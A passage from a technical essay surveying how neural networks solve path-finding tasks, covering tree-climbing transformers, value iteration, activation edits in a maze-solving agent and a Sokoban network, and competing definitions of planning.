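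## Transformers that trace a path back through a tree

In a tree, marks like those in Fang and Rajan's model are enough to choose every move. Researchers' most complete accounts of how transformers find routes also come from trees, including one of a model that starts at the goal and works back.

### One way up, many ways down

Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, but a node can have several children. In an example tree of 15 nodes, the root A has children B and C, B has D and E, and C has F and G. The other eight nodes are leaves (nodes without children): H and I under D, J and K under E, L and M under F, and N and O under G. The goal is K.

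Each route down from A passes three forks with two options each, so eight routes lead to the bottom, and only one ends at K. Nothing at A shows whether to take B or C. Each node below A has only one parent, so the only route up from K goes through E and B to A. Each extra level of forks adds one step to the route up but doubles the number of routes down, so a tree with six levels has 64 routes down.

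Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, measured how much the direction of the path affects a small transformer's accuracy. They trained a two-layer model on binary trees with 16 nodes. When the model wrote the path from the root to a given leaf, it got 54% of unseen examples right after 50 passes through the training data. When it wrote the path from the leaf to the root, it got 99.7% right after two passes. The upward path is easier because the model only has to look up the parent of the node it has just written, whereas for the downward path it has to determine which branch contains the leaf before it writes anything.

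### A value and a mark on the same tree

Suppose an agent can move up and down the 15-node tree and gets a reward of 1 for reaching K. With a discount factor of 0.9, value iteration gives the numbers in the second row below. The third row has a 1 for each node on the path from the root to K and a 0 for every other node.

| | A | B | E | K (goal) | J | D | C | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
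| Value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows give the same shortest route from every node. From L, an agent that follows the values goes to F, C, A, B, E and K. An agent that uses the marks takes the same route but needs one extra rule, which is to go up until it reaches a marked node and then follow the marks down.

The marks are enough to choose a path in a tree, but not once the graph has a loop. Suppose a new link lets the agent go from F to E. E now has two nodes leading into it, and tracing every link back from K marks A, B, C, E and F. Both of A's children are marked, so the marks don't show which one to choose. The values do, because B still has 0.9 and C has only 0.81. A network that solves trees perfectly may therefore not represent anything that decreases with distance from the goal.

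### Climbing one edge per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a six-layer transformer finds paths down a tree. The model has 1.2 million parameters and one attention head per layer. Its input lists the 15 edges of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The model then writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 new ones.

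On the 15-node tree, with K as the goal, the mechanism would work like this:

1. In the first layer, the second node of each edge collects the name of the first. The K in the edge E→K now also holds E. The last position in the text collects the name of the goal, K.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the edge that ends in K and copies E from it.
3. In the third layer, it looks for the edge that ends in E and copies B.
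4. In the fourth layer, it looks for the edge that ends in B and copies A, which is where the path has to start.

B is the child of A on this list, so the model writes B. It then repeats the whole climb to choose the next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in steps 2 to 4 *deduction heads*. Since the first layer only prepares the edges, six layers allow a climb of at most five edges. If the root is four edges above the goal, the climb ends early and the head in the sixth layer doesn't act as a deduction head.

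The probes' F1 scores support the first step. F1 combines missed and false detections and is 1 when there are none. After the first layer, a probe could read a complete edge from the edge's second node with an F1 of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. The score for reading the goal from positions on the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

To test whether the model uses the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues turned to *causal scrubbing*, a form of activation patching that swaps only activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right. Here, the hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the name of the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. They took two trees that had the same node at that height and gave the model the head's output from one while it was working on the other. The score is

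$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $L$ is an average error: with the swap, for a model that gives every token equal probability, and for the intact model. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1.

This is much stronger evidence than any probe of distance in the maze solvers, and it also helps show what the heads write. The two trees could differ everywhere except at one ancestor of the goal. If the head's output had held values for nodes all over the tree, and the model had used them, the swap should have caused errors, so the output seems to be the name of that ancestor. The test can't exclude a distance stored alongside the name, because the shared node was always at the same height above the goal. But the model doesn't need a distance, since only one child of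 its current node can be an ancestor of the goal.

The climb therefore starts at the goal, as value iteration does, but it doesn't spread through the whole tree. On the 15-node tree, value iteration would assign values to all 14 nodes other than K, including those under C, whereas the climb visits only three of the 14.

### Paths longer than five edges

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, so the climb from the goal often can't reach the model's current position. The model partly compensates by running other climbs in parallel at positions in the text that no longer hold anything useful, such as a comma or a node name that the model has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

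At each register token, the model selects a node and traces a chain up the tree from it. If one of these chains overlaps with the chain from the goal, the model can copy it to the last position and move up several levels at once. After the fourth layer, a probe recovered the expected partial chains from the register tokens with an F1 of 0.93. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that.

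These extra chains do not start at the goal. Most register tokens come before the goal in the text, so they can't depend on it, just as the features for openings in Spies and colleagues' maze models couldn't depend on the target. A register token's starting node depends mostly on the token's position. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared. On a long path, the model may therefore join a short chain from the goal to chains it would have built for any goal.

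When the chains don't meet, the model guesses the next step without using the goal. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those leading out of the current node. Each edge they attend to makes its upper node more likely as the next step and its lower node less likely. The model therefore prefers children that have children of their own. For example, if the current node has one such child and one leaf, only the first gets a boost.

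This works well because a long path leaves few nodes for side branches. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, so only three remain, and many of the branches they form are single leaves. A child with children of its own is therefore usually on the path.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing test, taking these mechanisms into account, and recovered most of the model's performance on paths of all lengths. This result is weaker than the one for short paths because they left the contributions of the register tokens and the edges to the last two layers untouched. They also analysed only lists that began with the leaves and ended with the root, although the model had trained on shuffled lists.

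Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the training and confirmed the main findings. They found that the original code measured accuracy token by token, so they counted a path as correct only if every node was right, and still got 99.9% accuracy. They say that nobody has yet explained exactly how the model merges its partial chains.

Transformers don't have to climb this slowly. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes models, trained on graph search, that store in each node's activations the set of nodes reachable from it. Merging these sets makes the distance covered grow exponentially with the number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a directed graph, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. They show that suitable weights exist at those depths,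 but their proof about training covers only two layers. A set of reachable nodes is another signal without distances, so it shows that a branch leads to the goal but not which of two such branches is shorter.

### How training can produce the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model only on paths from the root down, but it learned to work upward. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models in much the same way on star graphs, but those models ended up guessing the first node.

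Maltoni and Ferrara's results suggest why trees are easier. After one pass through the data, their six-layer model was much better at predicting nodes close to the goal than nodes far from it. It solved only a few of the shortest paths at that stage and learned longer ones later. The model has to climb only one or two edges to resolve a fork just above the goal, so it can learn that first and then extend the climb. A star graph has no such easy forks, because the only choice is at the start.

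Writing out the path seems to matter. When Maltoni and Ferrara asked the model only for a yes or no on whether the leaf was reachable from the root, it was at first right 80–90% of the time. They then noticed a flaw in how the trees were originally made. Away from the main path, a child always had a higher number than its parent, so any edge with a lower-numbered child had to start on the path. When they removed this clue, accuracy fell to 50–60%, close to guessing.

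Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that training can produce a climb of this kind. Their transformer has only one layer and can't climb several edges in one forward pass, so it outputs each step and uses that output as input for the next.

For the path from the goal to the root, one attention head is enough. Every edge is a single column of the input that contains the codes for a parent and a child. If the model is currently at node $i$, the head gives a score to each column according to its child $j$. Write $a_i$ for the code of node $i$ and $B$ for the trainable matrix. In the ideal solution,

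$$a_j^\top B\, a_i = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } j=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. The 15-node tree has 14 edges, and the input has two more columns for the root and the goal, so at the first step the right edge gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+15}.$$

All the weights in $B$ start at zero, so $\alpha = 0$ and each column gets 1/16 of the attention. At $\alpha = 5$, the correct edge gets 0.91, and at $\alpha = 10$ it gets 0.9993. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent keeps increasing the score for matching nodes while the other scores stay small. The number of steps needed to bring the error below any chosen level $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$.

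The model needs two attention heads to write the path from the root to the goal. It first writes the path upward (K to E, E to B, B to A), then downward (A to B, B to E, E to K). One head finds the next node, and the other tracks the direction and switches it at the root. On the way down, the first head looks up the steps already written and reverses them. Those steps contain only the path, so the model doesn't have to choose between branches. Yang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds this solution, in a number of training steps that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$.

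The training trees in the proof all have the same depth and two children at every fork, but the learned rule also works on trees of other shapes, as long as the node names come from the same set. In experiments, the error also fell towards zero on 1,024 varied test trees with up to three children per node.

The proof gives less evidence about whether a network would discover the backward method, because the training examples spell out the whole path from goal to root, even when the final answer runs the other way. Yang and colleagues also fixed several of the weight matrices in advance and supplied each edge as a pair, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' model had to assemble the pairs in its first layer. Yang and colleagues' model again carries a node's name from one step to the next, plus a code for the direction in the two-way version, but doesn't track how far it has come.

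### Marks on remembered moves

Fang and Rajan's transformer had a harder problem, because it could learn about a new maze only from its record of moves, with its weights fixed.

They compared it with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for each action in each place. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

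Here $\eta$ is a learning rate. Suppose an agent walks from A through B and E to K for the first time and finds a reward of 1. Only the last move, from E to K, gets a higher value. On a second walk along the same route, the value reaches the move from B to E, and on a third it reaches the move from A to B. Q-learning therefore needs repeated experience to carry value back over a long route. The transformer adapted to new environments with much less experience.

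The short range over which probes could read value in the tree maze is better evidence that the model avoids computing values than its speed is, since a network could run several rounds of backups over its memories in a single pass. The range probably isn't short because distant values are too small to detect. The farthest place is only 12 moves away and would still have a value of 0.31 with a discount factor of 0.9. However, three layers that each passed value back one step would reach about as far as the probes could read, so the model may compute some values near the reward.

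The transformer doesn't seem to use a model-based method, which would treat the remembered moves as a transition model and simulate a route when the agent has to choose. Its last layer needed only the memories of the agent's current place, so a simulation at that stage is unlikely. Fang and Rajan concluded that neither standard account fits. They think the model computes intermediate results in advance, stores them with its memories and looks them up when it has to act.

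The stored results include the marks. The path between the root and the reward doesn't depend on where the agent is, so the same marks work for every starting position, as a value map would.

It is less clear how the marks get there. A signal spreading outward from the reward would not explain why probes could also identify the marks early near the root. A signal spreading from parent to child can't easily explain this either, because the links at the root look the same whichever side the reward is on. The model might instead represent roughly where each place is. Marking places near the root would then depend only on which half or quarter of the tree contains the reward, while marking the forks in the middle would require finer distinctions. Fang and Rajan's suggestion of outward marking may still be right for the end of the path near the reward.

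In the open grid, the same kind of model seems to estimate the angle from the agent to the goal and choose a move in that direction. If the goal is three columns to the right and two rows up, moving right or up brings the agent closer, regardless of the other cells. This method requires accurate information about location but no values or marks, and the model appears to pass nothing from cell to cell.

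### Transformers that do carry a number

Transformers can also pass back an actual value. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods to which Q-learning belongs. These methods correct a value by comparing it with the reward and the value that came next. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out their construction, in which each layer performs one round of corrections over all the remembered moves:

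$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_{i} \bigl(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\bigr)\,\phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the code for the $i$-th place in the record, and $w_l^\top \phi_i$ is its estimated value after $l$ layers. If every place has its own entry in $w$ and the record is the walk from A to K, the first layer gives E a value of 1, the second gives B 0.9, and the third gives A 0.81. Value moves back from the reward by one recorded move per layer. But the layers take no maximum over actions, so they estimate the value of the behaviour in the record, which can be far below the best possible value.

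That construction uses particular weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such numbers in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict the next token. While the model solved three simple reinforcement learning tasks from examples in its input, some of its features closely matched temporal-difference errors, the bracketed corrections in the formula. Changing those features disrupted the model's later errors and action values, so the model uses them. This is firmer evidence of a value-like number than any of the tree models provides. But it concerns corrections made as the model reads about rewards, so it is little evidence of whether value would spread across a map from a goal named in advance.

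## Tests for value spreading from a goal, applied to the cases

A maze-solving network could spread value across a map from the goal, fill dead ends, or use a learned shortcut, a rule such as heading straight for the goal that usually works on the training mazes without tracing a route. These methods often produce the same path, so telling them apart takes experiments in which they would produce different results. Finding a value-like number in a network, as Demircan and colleagues did in Llama, isn't enough to establish whether value spreads from a goal.

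### Predictions on the ring

The ring of eight cells makes the predictions easy to work out. Suppose the cells run round the edge of a 3 × 3 square with a wall in the middle. The goal, cell 0, is in a corner, and the start, cell 3, is in the middle of a side. As before, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The straight-line solver always moves to the open neighbour with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal.

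| Experiment | Value spreading from the goal | Dead-end filling | Straight-line shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record when the goal first affects each cell | After as many sweeps as the cell is moves away | Never, because nothing closes | At once, or after a delay set by distance across the grid |
| Move the goal to cell 5 | All eight values change, and the agent leaves the start for cell 4 | The whole ring stays open | The agent leaves for cell 4 |
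| Wall off cell 1 | The agent leaves for cell 4 | Cell 2 closes, and the long route remains | The agent still goes to cell 2 and gets stuck |
| Wall off cell 4 instead | The other cells keep their values | Cells 5, 6 and 7 close | No change |
| Start with cell 1 walled off, then open it to make a loop | The agent takes the short route | Both routes stay open | The agent takes the short route |
| Hold cell 2's internal number at 2, or hold the cell open | The agent heads for cell 2 from everywhere else | No change | No change, because no cell has a number of this kind |
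| Add a goal at cell 5 worth 0.5 | The agent goes to cell 0 | The whole ring stays open | The agent goes to cell 5 |

### Running the tests on a network

**Arrival time.** One way to measure arrival is to run the network with and without the goal and note when each cell's activations first differ. This can mislead in a maze without loops, because removing the goal can leave a dead end that fills from the goal's old position at one cell per pass, the same speed at which value would spread. Side passages distinguish the two processes, because dead-end filling closes them on the same pass with or without a goal, while value reaches them at a time set by their distance from the goal.

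Removing the start instead of the goal shows whether a similar signal also comes from the start, as the positive numbers did in FAR AI's maze solver. In a network with attention, the goal can affect every cell within one layer, so it is better to record when each cell's activations settle. The prediction is then only that a cell's value shouldn't settle before the values of the cells on its route to the goal. The time a signal takes to reach a cell matches the cell's distance from the goal most clearly in He and Wu's planner, but they built that behaviour in.

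One test is to move the goal. In a maze without loops, this changes the dead-end-filling solution only along the route between the old and new positions, but it changes value at every cell that isn't equally far from both. The informative cells are therefore far from the old and new solution paths, and researchers who look only at the drawn path will miss them.

**Adding a wall.** A wall at cell 1 distinguishes the straight-line solver from value iteration and dead-end filling, which both switch to the long route. A wall at cell 4 is better for telling those two apart. The two fronts from the goal meet there, so no other cell's best route passes through it and no other value changes. Dead-end filling, however, now has a dead end to fill, and it erases everything on that side of the ring.

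**Adding a loop.** The straight-line solver passes this test on the ring only because the short route starts roughly toward the goal. In a fairer test, the shorter side of the loop would first lead away from the goal. A solver that floods the maze from the starting point could still pass, so the result has to be combined with arrival times.

**Overwriting a cell.** The researcher has to hold the new value in place, because value iteration recovers from a momentary change, as Bansal and colleagues' network did. If cell 2's value on the ring is briefly set to 2, the increase passes back and forth between neighbouring cells and shrinks, and every cell has its old value back by the ninth sweep.

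Raising a number in a dead end distinguishes value iteration from dead-end filling more clearly than lowering the number at cell 2. Both methods can be made to take the long route, dead-end filling by holding cell 2 closed and value iteration by lowering its number. Under value iteration, though, there is an exact threshold, and the agent's first move should switch when the number held at cell 2 falls below 0.729, the value of cell 4. If a cell in a dead end is held at a high value, the agent should enter the dead end, while dead-end filling would treat a cell held open there as a third endpoint and draw a branch to it.

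**Two unequal goals.** Only this test separates value from distance. With a second goal worth 0.5 at cell 5, the start is two moves from the smaller reward and three from the larger. An agent following a distance map would go to cell 5, but one following a value map would go to cell 0, because the larger reward is worth 0.81 from the start and the smaller one 0.45. Even from cell 4, next to the smaller goal, the agent following value should make the four-move trip to the larger one, which is worth 0.729 from there. As the smaller reward rises, this agent's choice at the start should switch when that reward reaches 0.9, the discount factor, so the test also measures that factor.

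Most maze solvers have been trained with only one kind of goal, so they would need retraining to represent what different goals are worth. A VIN might not, since a researcher could add a second, lower peak to its reward map by hand.

### Moving the goal inside a trained agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, moved a goal by editing a network's activations without changing the maze. The agent was a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters. Lauro Langosco and others had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 random mazes without loops. Its input is a small colour image of the maze. It starts at the bottom left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block at the top right.

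When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to these two places separate at a *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances alone: the number of moves from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

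The apparent effect of straight-line distance from the decision square hints that the agent uses a shortcut, because discounted reward depends only on the number of moves. But the two measures are closely correlated, and dropping either one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Mini and colleagues suspect that both affect the agent's choice, though they are more confident about the number of moves.

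About halfway through, the network represents the maze with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with positive numbers around the cheese, wherever it was. To test them, they replaced the values in all 11 with those from the same channels for another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

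Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the contrast was much smaller. The swap changed move probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was at a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast is weaker than one would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location. However, these averages can hide large changes at a few important squares.

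The most striking edit changed one number out of 32,768. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated

$$P = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the only direct path from the start to the target, $s_i$ is the square where the agent makes move $a_i$, and $\pi$ gives the agent's probability of making it. $P$ is thus a typical probability per move, which makes long and short paths comparable.

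On 13 × 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a weaker edit to all 11 channels. With a $P$ of 0.647, the agent has only about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-move path without deviating, though it can still reach the target after correcting a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

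Success also depended on the target's position, falling as the target moved farther from the path the agent usually takes between the start and the top-right corner. The edits raised $P$ above its value for the unedited agent at every distance, but the agent's tendency to go to the corner worked against them.

These experiments show that the network uses a movable signal for the goal, but not that it has a value map. The swaps between mazes are good evidence that the 11 channels don't contain one. Two mazes with cheese in the same place usually have different walls, so the path to the cheese differs in length from most squares. If the channels contained a value map, importing them from another maze should often send the agent the wrong way, but the move at the decision square changed in only 11% of mazes.

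Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference from the network's activations usually made the agent behave as though the cheese weren't there. The difference from one maze also worked in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This is further evidence against a map of values, because such a map would have depended on the walls.

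The edit to channel 55 resembles moving the single 1 in a VIN's goal image. It changes the input to whatever computes the route in later layers, which Mini and colleagues did not examine for values. About half of the network's 15 layers come after the edited point. That is too few for values to spread across a large maze at one cell per layer, but the network shrinks the image, so a layer can cover more than one cell. The mazes had no loops, so the agent's routes can't show whether it compares distances either.

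### Making a plan travel farther

Mini and colleagues edited the goal, but researchers can also edit the weights that spread a signal from it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this in a recurrent convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network stores its planned moves as activations on the squares concerned, and its kernels extend these plans square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, and on much larger ones the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's stored state by 1.2 let the plans travel farther. The network could then solve zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares instead of 15 × 15, and a 40 × 40 version of another level that it had previously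 solved only at 20 × 20. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on that second level got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. This is direct evidence that the spreading produces the route, but the network spreads a plan, not a value. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two half-finished plans that each needed two more squares, it chose the plan with a total length of 13 over the one with a length of 7. It normally finds short routes only because their two halves meet sooner.

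### The cases compared

The last column of this table lists tests for which the studies discussed so far report no result.

| Case | Where the signal starts | What it carries | Spreading built in or learned | Shown to affect the route? | Tests remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | Goal | Value, on an arbitrary scale | Built in, with learned rewards and kernels | By design, though the final layer may correct the map | Arrival times, overwriting, unequal goals |
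| CALVIN, MVProp and DT-VIN | Goal | Value | Built in, with learned walls and rewards | By design | Overwriting, unequal goals |
| GPPN | Goal | Unknown | Local updates built in, content learned | No | Arrival times, overwriting, unequal goals |
| Graph network with ten connections | Source node | Distance | Minimum built in, addition learned | Yes, by removing the connections | Overwriting, unequal goals |
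| CRAM+z of Hoover and colleagues | Goal | Sum over walks, fading with length | Built in, except the rate of fading | Yes, since the model without it fails on loops | Overwriting, unequal goals |
| Planner of He and Wu | Goal | Distance, as arrival time | Built in | Partly, since the control also searched differently | Overwriting, unequal goals |
| DT-Net | Dead ends, and perhaps both endpoints | Whether a cell is on the path | Learned | Only from outputs, which match dead-end filling | Arrival times on many mazes, overwriting |
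| HRM and TRM | Unknown | Unknown | Learned, if present | The states matter, but their content is unclear | Arrival times, moving the goal, overwriting, unequal goals |
| Stan and Terry | No spreading found | Openings between cells | Map learned | Yes, for the openings | Moving the goal, loops, overwriting distances |
| Tree transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues | Goal | Names of the goal's ancestors | Learned | Yes, by swapping activations | Loops, unequal goals |
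| Transformer of Fang and Rajan | Perhaps the reward | Marks on remembered moves | Learned | Not directly | Loops, overwriting marks |
| Cheese-seeking agent of Mini and colleagues | Cheese | Position of the cheese | Signal learned, no spreading shown | Yes, by editing activations | Arrival times, loops, unequal goals |
| Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues | Boxes and targets | Planned moves | Learned, through local updates | Yes, by editing activations and weights | Unequal goals |

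A value or a distance clearly spreads from the goal only where designers supplied most of the mechanism. The graph network comes closest to being an exception. It had to learn to add edge lengths, but its designers built in the minimum over neighbours and trained it to output distances. In the networks freer to find their own method, every signal with good causal evidence carries a node's name, a planned move, an opening or the position of the cheese, rather than a value or a distance.

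This could easily reflect the training tasks rather than what networks tend to learn. A network can solve a tree or a maze without loops by marking the path, and a maze with loops and one goal by computing distance to the goal. It needs value only when rewards or costs differ, and none of these studies reports training a network to choose between goals of unequal worth. The results of Knutson and colleagues fit this explanation, since DT-Net was trained on mazes without loops. Training a network on mazes with loops and two kinds of goal would be a much fairer test of whether value maps emerge without being built in.

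HRM and TRM are probably the best candidates for a learned value map, because they solve mazes with loops. Their "unknown" in the table doesn't mean that researchers looked for one and found none.

A useful first experiment on HRM would need no new training. A researcher could run the released model on one maze with the goal in two places and record when each cell's state settles in both runs. Although the standard test mazes all have long paths, each contains cells at many distances from its goal, so one maze is enough to measure the order in which cells settle. If the order followed distance from the goal in both runs, the next step would be to find which numbers in the model produce that order and hold one fixed.

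## Planning or fixed routing: the arguments

Even if such an experiment found a value map in HRM, researchers could still disagree about whether HRM plans. They already disagree about whether value iteration counts as planning, although every step of that algorithm is known. They disagree partly over what "planning" means, and the main definitions classify maze-solving methods differently.

### Definitions by model, by search and by behaviour

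In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model of an environment and produces or improves a policy for acting in it. A model is anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Planning can happen in the background, improving the policy for many states well before the agent reaches them, or it can start when the agent reaches a state and end with the choice of one move. Sutton and Barto classify dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, as background planning.

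*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter condition. It calls a system an *optimizer* only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did all the searching. On this view, whether a network that always finds the exit is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it.

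In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) take the opposite approach and prefer to judge planning by behaviour. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They look for a network that copes with new situations, learns from fairly little data, and does better when it has more time to compute.

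Guez and colleagues' own network, DRC, stacks convolutional layers with LSTM memory and runs the stack several times per move. It has no built-in planning algorithm. They trained it by reinforcement learning and compared it with a VIN, an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet (a deeper convolutional network). The table shows the percentage of problems each network solved after a given number of training steps.

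| Network | 32 × 32 grid world, 1 million | 32 × 32 grid world, 10 million | Sokoban, 20 million | Sokoban, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 30 | 99 | 80 | 99 |
| VIN | 80 | 97 | 12 | 56 |
| CNN | 3 | 90 | 25 | 92 |
| ResNet | – | – | 14 | 96 |

The VIN learned fastest in the grid world, where its built-in structure fits the problem. In Sokoban it came last, well behind the plain CNN. A VIN's internal states are positions on a grid, but a Sokoban plan also has to keep track of the boxes. So a network can plan by Sutton and Barto's definition and still look like a poor planner from its behaviour, because its model leaves out information the task requires.

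DRC also solved considerably more Sokoban levels when it was given extra computation time before its first move. Later evidence from the internal activity of such networks also supports the view that they plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a DRC agent trained on levels with four boxes. The agent still formed internal plans connecting boxes to targets on levels with five or six boxes.

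Behaviour is less reliable evidence of planning in mazes. DT-Net learned on 9 × 9 mazes, solves far larger ones, and needs more iterations to do so. It therefore has at least two of the three properties, yet its answers match those of dead-end filling. If dead-end filling doesn't count as planning, behaviour on ordinary test mazes is not enough to establish whether DT-Net plans.

### The case for planning

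The argument from Sutton and Barto's definition is short:

1. A computation is planning if it takes a model of an environment and produces a policy for it.
2. A map of a maze, together with the rule for how moves work, is a model, because it determines where each move leads.
3. Value iteration takes this model and a reward, and produces a move for every open cell.
4. So value iteration is planning, and a network that carries it out on a new maze is planning too.

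The textbook allows for planning with a wrong model. The resulting policy is likely to be worse, but the process that produced it is still planning. This is a reply to the possible objection that a VIN has no proper model because its kernels are the same everywhere and value can leak through its walls. A VIN that sends its agent into a wall has planned badly, using a model in which agents can walk through walls but incur a penalty.

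The definition itself is easier to attack because it covers any computation with the right input and output, including some that never weigh alternative courses of action. Many people would say that weighing alternatives is essential to planning. To satisfy them, the argument needs a further premise, that value iteration compares alternative routes. This can be proved for a maze where each move has only one possible outcome.

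### How 160 updates compare a million routes

Start value iteration with every estimate at zero. After $k$ sweeps, the number at cell $s$ is the best total reward that any sequence of $k$ moves from $s$ could collect:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_k} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1} R_t.$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the moves and $R_t$ is the reward for the $t$-th. Any moves after reaching the goal are worth nothing.

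The proof adds one move at a time. For a single move, the formula is just the first sweep. Suppose it holds for $k$ moves. The next sweep takes the best first move, counting its reward plus $\gamma$ times the best total for the $k$ moves that follow:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a_1}\Bigl[R_1 + \gamma \max_{a_2,\dots,a_{k+1}} \sum_{t=2}^{k+1} \gamma^{t-2} R_t\Bigr] = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_{k+1}} \sum_{t=1}^{k+1} \gamma^{t-1} R_t.$$

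The two maxima combine into one because the first reward doesn't depend on the later moves, and multiplying by a positive $\gamma$ doesn't change which continuation is best.

Thirty-two sequences of five moves are possible from the start of the open ring. Four reach the goal in three moves and earn a reward of 0.81. Another four take all five moves, one by going the long way round and three by stepping back once, and earn 0.6561. The other 24 earn nothing. Value iteration also gives 0.81 after five sweeps, without listing the sequences.

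With 20 moves, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, sequences from each cell, but twenty sweeps over eight cells take only 160 updates. The algorithm needs fewer updates because sequences that arrive at the same cell with the same number of moves left have the same best continuation, which it computes only once. At the fifth sweep, the update at the start compares 0.81 for moving to cell 2 with 0.6561 for moving to cell 4. Each number is the value of the best of 16 sequences, and earlier maxima have already eliminated the other 15.

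A search through a tree of possible moves would reach the same 0.81 by following all 32 branches and passing the best total back up. Sutton and Barto point out that such a search uses the same backups as value iteration, and differs mainly in concentrating them on states that the agent might soon reach. If a program that explores the tree branch by branch is planning, it would be odd to say that it stops planning when a programmer makes it store results it has already worked out.

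The identity has limits. If moves can fail, value iteration compares policies that respond to what happens, rather than fixed sequences of moves. The identity also requires that a higher value at one cell never lowers the score of a move that leads there. A VIN's learned kernels can have negative weights, which break this rule, so a trained VIN may not be comparing routes in this sense at all. DT-VIN's softmax prevents negative weights.

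### The case for routing

Many routers in computer networks have also found short paths by running the Bellman–Ford update together. Each router keeps a table of its distance to every destination, sends the table to its neighbours and updates it from theirs.

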